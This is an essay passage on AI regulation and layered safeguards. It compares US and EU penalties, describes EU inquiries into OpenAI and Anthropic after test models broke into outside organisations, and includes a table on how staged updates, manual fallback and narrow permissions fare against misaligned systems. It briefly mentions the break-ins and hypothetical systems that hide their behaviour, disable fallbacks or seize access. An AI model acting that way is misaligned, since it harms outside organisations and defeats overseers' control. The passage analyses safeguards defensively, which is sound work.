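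The penalties differ greatly too. SB 53 caps them at $1 million per violation. The Commission can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3 per cent of its yearly sales, or $1.5 billion for a company with sales of $50 billion.

### The EU investigations

The first real test of the capability-based approach may come from the security tests in which OpenAI's and Anthropic's models broke into other organisations. In October 2026 the Commission sent both companies requests for information. In *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, Constantin (2026) relayed a Euronews report that the EU's AI Office was investigating them, and added that lawyers disagreed about whether the Act applied.

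On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or be delayed until January. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, quotes a spokesperson who would confirm only that the Commission had asked for information and was assessing the replies. The Commission wanted more detail about the breaches, including whether they had affected any EU-based organisations.

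The main legal difficulty is that the Act exempts research, and the break-ins happened during tests. Stanciuc recounts that Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The exemption doesn't cover tests in real-world conditions, but it is debatable whether a test that reached real companies by mistake counts as one.

If the Commission does act, it will use rules for very capable models to investigate a failure that began, in Anthropic's case, with an internet connection nobody knew was open. A law based on capability can therefore deal with ordinary faults if they happen at a company with a powerful enough model. Likewise, the high-risk rules would cover a traffic system with a misaligned goal as well as one with a bug. Once a law covers a system, it can apply to either kind of failure.

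### Which precautions stop which failure?

Precautions are less flexible than laws, because some of them work only if the system isn't trying to get around them.

| Precaution | Against an ordinary fault | Against a misaligned goal |
|---|---|---|
| Staged updates | Good, if the fault appears quickly | Poor, if the system behaves well until everyone has it |
| Diverse suppliers | Good, because fewer systems fail together | Some help, but models from different companies can share flaws |
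| Manual fallback | Good, if staff practise using it | Good, unless the system can disable it |
| Narrow permissions | Good, because each error does less damage | Good, until the system can gain access for itself |
| Alignment training | Almost none for a coding error | Addresses the cause, but not reliably |
| Capability evaluations | Some, if they reveal what a system can't do | Show what a system could do, not what it will do |

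Narrow permissions and manual fallback give the most protection for the money and effort they require, because they help with both kinds of failure and nobody has to know in advance which kind is coming. But they take up money or time every day, even if disaster never comes. A utility has to pay people to practise running the grid by hand, and an agent that must ask before each action saves its users less time.

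The break-ins during security tests showed that capability evaluations can also create risks, as Perrow warned safety devices can. But without these evaluations, developers would know much less about which models need strict limits.

No single precaution is reliable enough to prevent a catastrophe, so engineers use several at once, a practice called *defence in depth*. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) explains that this works best when the safeguards fail independently. Ten independent safeguards that each fail 10 per cent of the time would all fail together only once in ten billion times. If a common cause always made them fail in the same conditions, the chance of disaster would still be 10 per cent.

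Dung and Mai compared seven techniques for aligning AI and tentatively concluded that many could fail for the same reasons. For example, several might fail at once if AI capability jumped suddenly, or if a company were unwilling to accept the *safety tax*, the performance or money it must give up to make a system safe. Their analysis is theoretical and leaves out monitoring and other measures that limit harm from a system that is already misaligned. They consider those measures promising additions because they work so differently from the seven techniques.

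Choosing a less reliable safeguard can therefore be sensible. Suppose a company's existing safeguards all fail together 10 per cent of the time. It could add another safeguard of the same kind that would fail in half of those cases, leaving a 5 per cent chance of disaster. Or it could add an unrelated safeguard, such as a manual cut-off, that fails 30 per cent of the time. That would leave a 3 per cent chance, even though the cut-off fails more often than any of the existing safeguards.

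### Does attention to one danger starve the other?

Some critics argue that talk of hostile superintelligence takes money, talent and political effort away from making today's systems reliable. Others argue that focusing on everyday failures makes AI safety look like routine product testing and leaves nobody preparing for a system that works against people. Both arguments assume that attention to one danger takes attention away from the other.

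There is some evidence against this. In survey experiments with more than 10,000 people, the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) found that reading about existential risk from AI did not make people less concerned about its immediate harms. But those harms were mostly ones such as bias and misinformation, not failing infrastructure, and the experiments measured concern, not funding. Legislators who have just passed a law about frontier models may well feel that they have dealt with AI.

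Work on the two kinds of failure often doesn't compete directly for money, because different organizations pay for it. A water company, for example, buys backup pumps with its own money, not with an AI laboratory's alignment budget. In the Delphi study, Saeri and colleagues found that experts assigned the most responsibility for nearly every risk to governments and developers of general-purpose models. But one expert thought that whoever puts a system to use is mainly responsible for robustness, since they decide whether the system suits the job.

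The two jobs conflict when the same people have to do both, as may have happened to the bank staff who rushed out security repairs before the November 2026 outages. The case for precautions that work against both kinds of failure is strongest where staff and money are short.
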